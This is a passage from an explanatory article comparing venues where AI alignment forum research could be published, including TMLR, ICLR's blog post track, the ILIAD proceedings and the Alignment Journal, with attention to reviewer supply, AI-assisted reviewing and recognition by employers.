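The journal is archival, so acceptance rules out other options. Authors can submit an expanded version of a conference or workshop paper, but they must disclose the earlier paper and add something more substantial than proofs they cut for length.

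### Transactions on Machine Learning Research

TMLR is closer to a conventional machine learning venue. It has traditionally used double-blind review, and its paper template includes a setting for preprints that show author names. A forum post should therefore cause no more difficulty there than at ICML, though authors need to check the current author guide.

Its main advantage over the conferences is that authors can submit whenever they are ready. The gaps between the NeurIPS deadline in May 2026, the ICLR deadline in September, the ICML deadline in January 2027 and the same date in May 2027 are 142, 119 and 104 days. If a team finishes its paper on a random day of that year, its average wait for the next deadline is

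(142² + 119² + 104²) / (2 × 365) ≈ 62 days.

Submitting to TMLR saves those two months, not counting any difference in reviewing speed. Some teams would save less time because they would take longer to finish without a deadline.

Since October 2025, selected TMLR papers have also been eligible for presentation at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS (2026) chose 88 journal papers for its December meeting, 64 of them from TMLR. A forum author could therefore publish in TMLR and still reach the same audience as a conference paper, although selection isn't guaranteed.

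TMLR is under strain from its own growth. In 2026, it limited how many papers each author may submit per year and began adding one AI-generated review to the human reviews of every submission. The AI review assesses only whether the work is sound. One of the journal's editors-in-chief invited authors to discuss ten papers headed for desk rejection, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. In August, the editors also gave clear writing more weight in their decisions, so a forum author who relies on the community's private vocabulary would have to explain it.

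### ICLR's blog post track

ICLR has reviewed blog posts as well as papers since 2022. Under its 2026 instructions, authors remove their names and submit the post to a shared GitHub repository. Software then publishes it as a public web page, which reviewers read before filing their reviews on OpenReview.

ICLR asks reviewers not to look at the repository's history, because it can reveal who submitted the post. ICLR openly gives up total anonymity because in 2022 many posts needed reworking when they finally went online. It argues that the process is no less double-blind than reviewing a paper that is already on arXiv. That is roughly right, but a reviewer has to search for an arXiv paper, while the history is a few clicks from the post. Authors can hide their identity by submitting from a new GitHub account with no identifying details, as ICLR suggests.

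It is unclear whether a post already on LessWrong is eligible. Neither the instructions nor ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* for 2026 mentions posts that are public elsewhere. ICLR's main dual-submission policy exempts websites without peer review, and the blog track is probably no stricter, but an author would need to email the organisers to be sure.

The restrictions on subject matter may be a greater problem. ICLR's 2024 *Call For Blogposts* asked for posts about work already published at a leading venue, which left out most original forum results. The 2026 call was broader, inviting reviews of past work, new perspectives on existing ideas, discussions of problems in the field or of AI's effects on society, and research ideas that had been tried without success. The post about the chemistry test would have fitted the last category if the researcher had found no drop in scores, but her actual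 result has no obvious place. ICLR also forbids authors from advertising their own or their laboratory's past publications in a post, so a summary of their own earlier paper would not qualify.

The deadline for 2026 was 7 December 2025, with decisions on 21 February. Those whose posts were accepted could present a poster at the conference. A web search found no call for 2027.

### The ILIAD proceedings

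The organisers of ILIAD created its proceedings to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. The first issue contained nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference. ILIAD took submissions for the second issue until 25 June 2025 and tied it to ODYSSEY, a conference held in Berkeley that August. Submissions were public, with partial anonymity.

The editors' standard for originality suited forum work. Replying to a reader's comment on Gietelink Oldenziel's *Proceedings of ILIAD*, they welcomed review and taxonomy papers and suggested one comparing definitions of "agent" from academic work and the Alignment Forum. They cared less about whether a paper was new enough to "deserve" publication than about whether at least a few researchers would find it much more useful than existing work.

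ODYSSEY also served as a trial for the Alignment Journal, which has the same parent organisation. It offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 for writing the public summary. The average cost was about $850 a paper. The organisers had expected authors and reviewers to quarrel over the summaries, but there was very little conflict. One anonymous reviewer, for example, called a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson a fairly straightforward extension of known results that was still useful. First reports arrived promptly but later replies were slow, so perhaps payment should depend on the whole exchange.

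Authors who want to publish a fuller version at a main conference can't assume that the workshop exemption applies. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML exempt workshops that publish no proceedings, but ILIAD publishes its proceedings.

### Attempts to review posts on the Alignment Forum

In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* (2021), Shimi, Collman and Perret tried reviewing posts on the forum itself to learn what peer review for alignment might look like. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021), Shimi asked readers to nominate posts. One of the reviews that followed was of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", a post about what AI researchers could build with a trillion times more computing power. The reviewers also considered a service for polished research, in which authors could request a review and posts that passed would be tagged.

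A reader objected that public criticism could be painful enough to discourage people from writing, and asked whether authors could refuse a review. The reply was that anyone who posts research on an open forum should value a thoughtful review, though the team agreed that it should at least warn authors first. A commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts*, a later appeal for volunteers, doubted that forum reviews would engage with a paper's details. The commenter thought that existing comments seldom did, and that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge those details.

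The project produced some reviews but no permanent system. The nearest thing today is the LessWrong Review, in which users reassess older posts each year and the site features the best fifty or so. Some reviews are careful. One reviewer reported spending about eight hours on a post and its accompanying paper, half of it rereading the paper and earlier research. But a post isn't eligible until the end of the following year, so a result posted in January 2026 would wait almost two years. That is too late to help a student looking for a job or to correct an error before others build on it.

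Outside organisations could review posts instead. The Unjournal commissions public evaluations of research that is already online, mainly in economics and policy. In 2026 it was considering whether to evaluate a post by the philosopher Toby Ord on how well reinforcement learning scales, and whether to take on more technical AI safety research without duplicating the Alignment Journal's work (*Team Discussion*, 2026). Such an evaluation would give readers an expert opinion without making the author rewrite the post as a paper, and the author could still submit the work to a conference.

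### Can a small field find enough reviewers?

A venue devoted to alignment can choose reviewers who know the forum literature, but many of them will also know the authors. To address this, the Alignment Journal recruits from neighbouring subjects such as statistics and economics, lets researchers nominate themselves, and normally invites no more than one reviewer suggested by the authors. Self-nomination attracts people who are keen to read the paper, but some of them will be the author's friends or rivals. In April the founders had not yet settled a policy on conflicts of interest.

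Payment should attract busy experts, but the founders expect that most government employees, including those at the UK AI Security Institute, and foreign students on some visas could not accept it. They can send the money to a charity instead, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive.

AI may reduce the shortage of reviewers faster than payment does. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) experimentally compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts, including reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. If the same is true of alignment theory, spending about $3,000 a paper on human reviewers becomes harder to justify. A report from a specialised AI service costs $30 to $50 and takes about half an hour. The Alignment Journal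 plans to give reviewers such a report only after they have filed their own, so that it doesn't shape their first opinion.

Even at a journal where human reviewers see authors' names, an AI reviewer can also read a copy with the names removed. An editor could then check whether the human reviewers were noticeably kinder to a well-known author or harsher to an unknown one. A model with web access could still find the signed preprint, so the editor would have to switch that access off.

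### Will employers recognise the publication?

For a student applying for academic jobs, TMLR is the safest of these alternatives, because hiring committees can see its papers on the programmes of conferences they already know. ICLR acknowledges that few researchers keep an active blog partly because blog posts are less recognised than standard publications.

The Alignment Journal plans permanent identifiers for its articles, awards for the best ones and other features that universities expect. Its advisers include the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Their names may reassure a committee, but the journal has no record of published papers to judge. Safety organisations may care less about that, since they can learn more about a paper from a signed summary by an expert they trust than from the venue's name.

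An author can limit the risk by submitting to a journal between conference deadlines. Someone who submitted to the Alignment Journal on the day it opened to everyone had 92 days before the ICML deadline of 22 January 2027. A rejection within that time would not delay the ICML submission, and the author could use the reviews to improve the paper. If the journal had not decided by then, the author would have to withdraw the paper before sending it to ICML, to avoid a dual submission.
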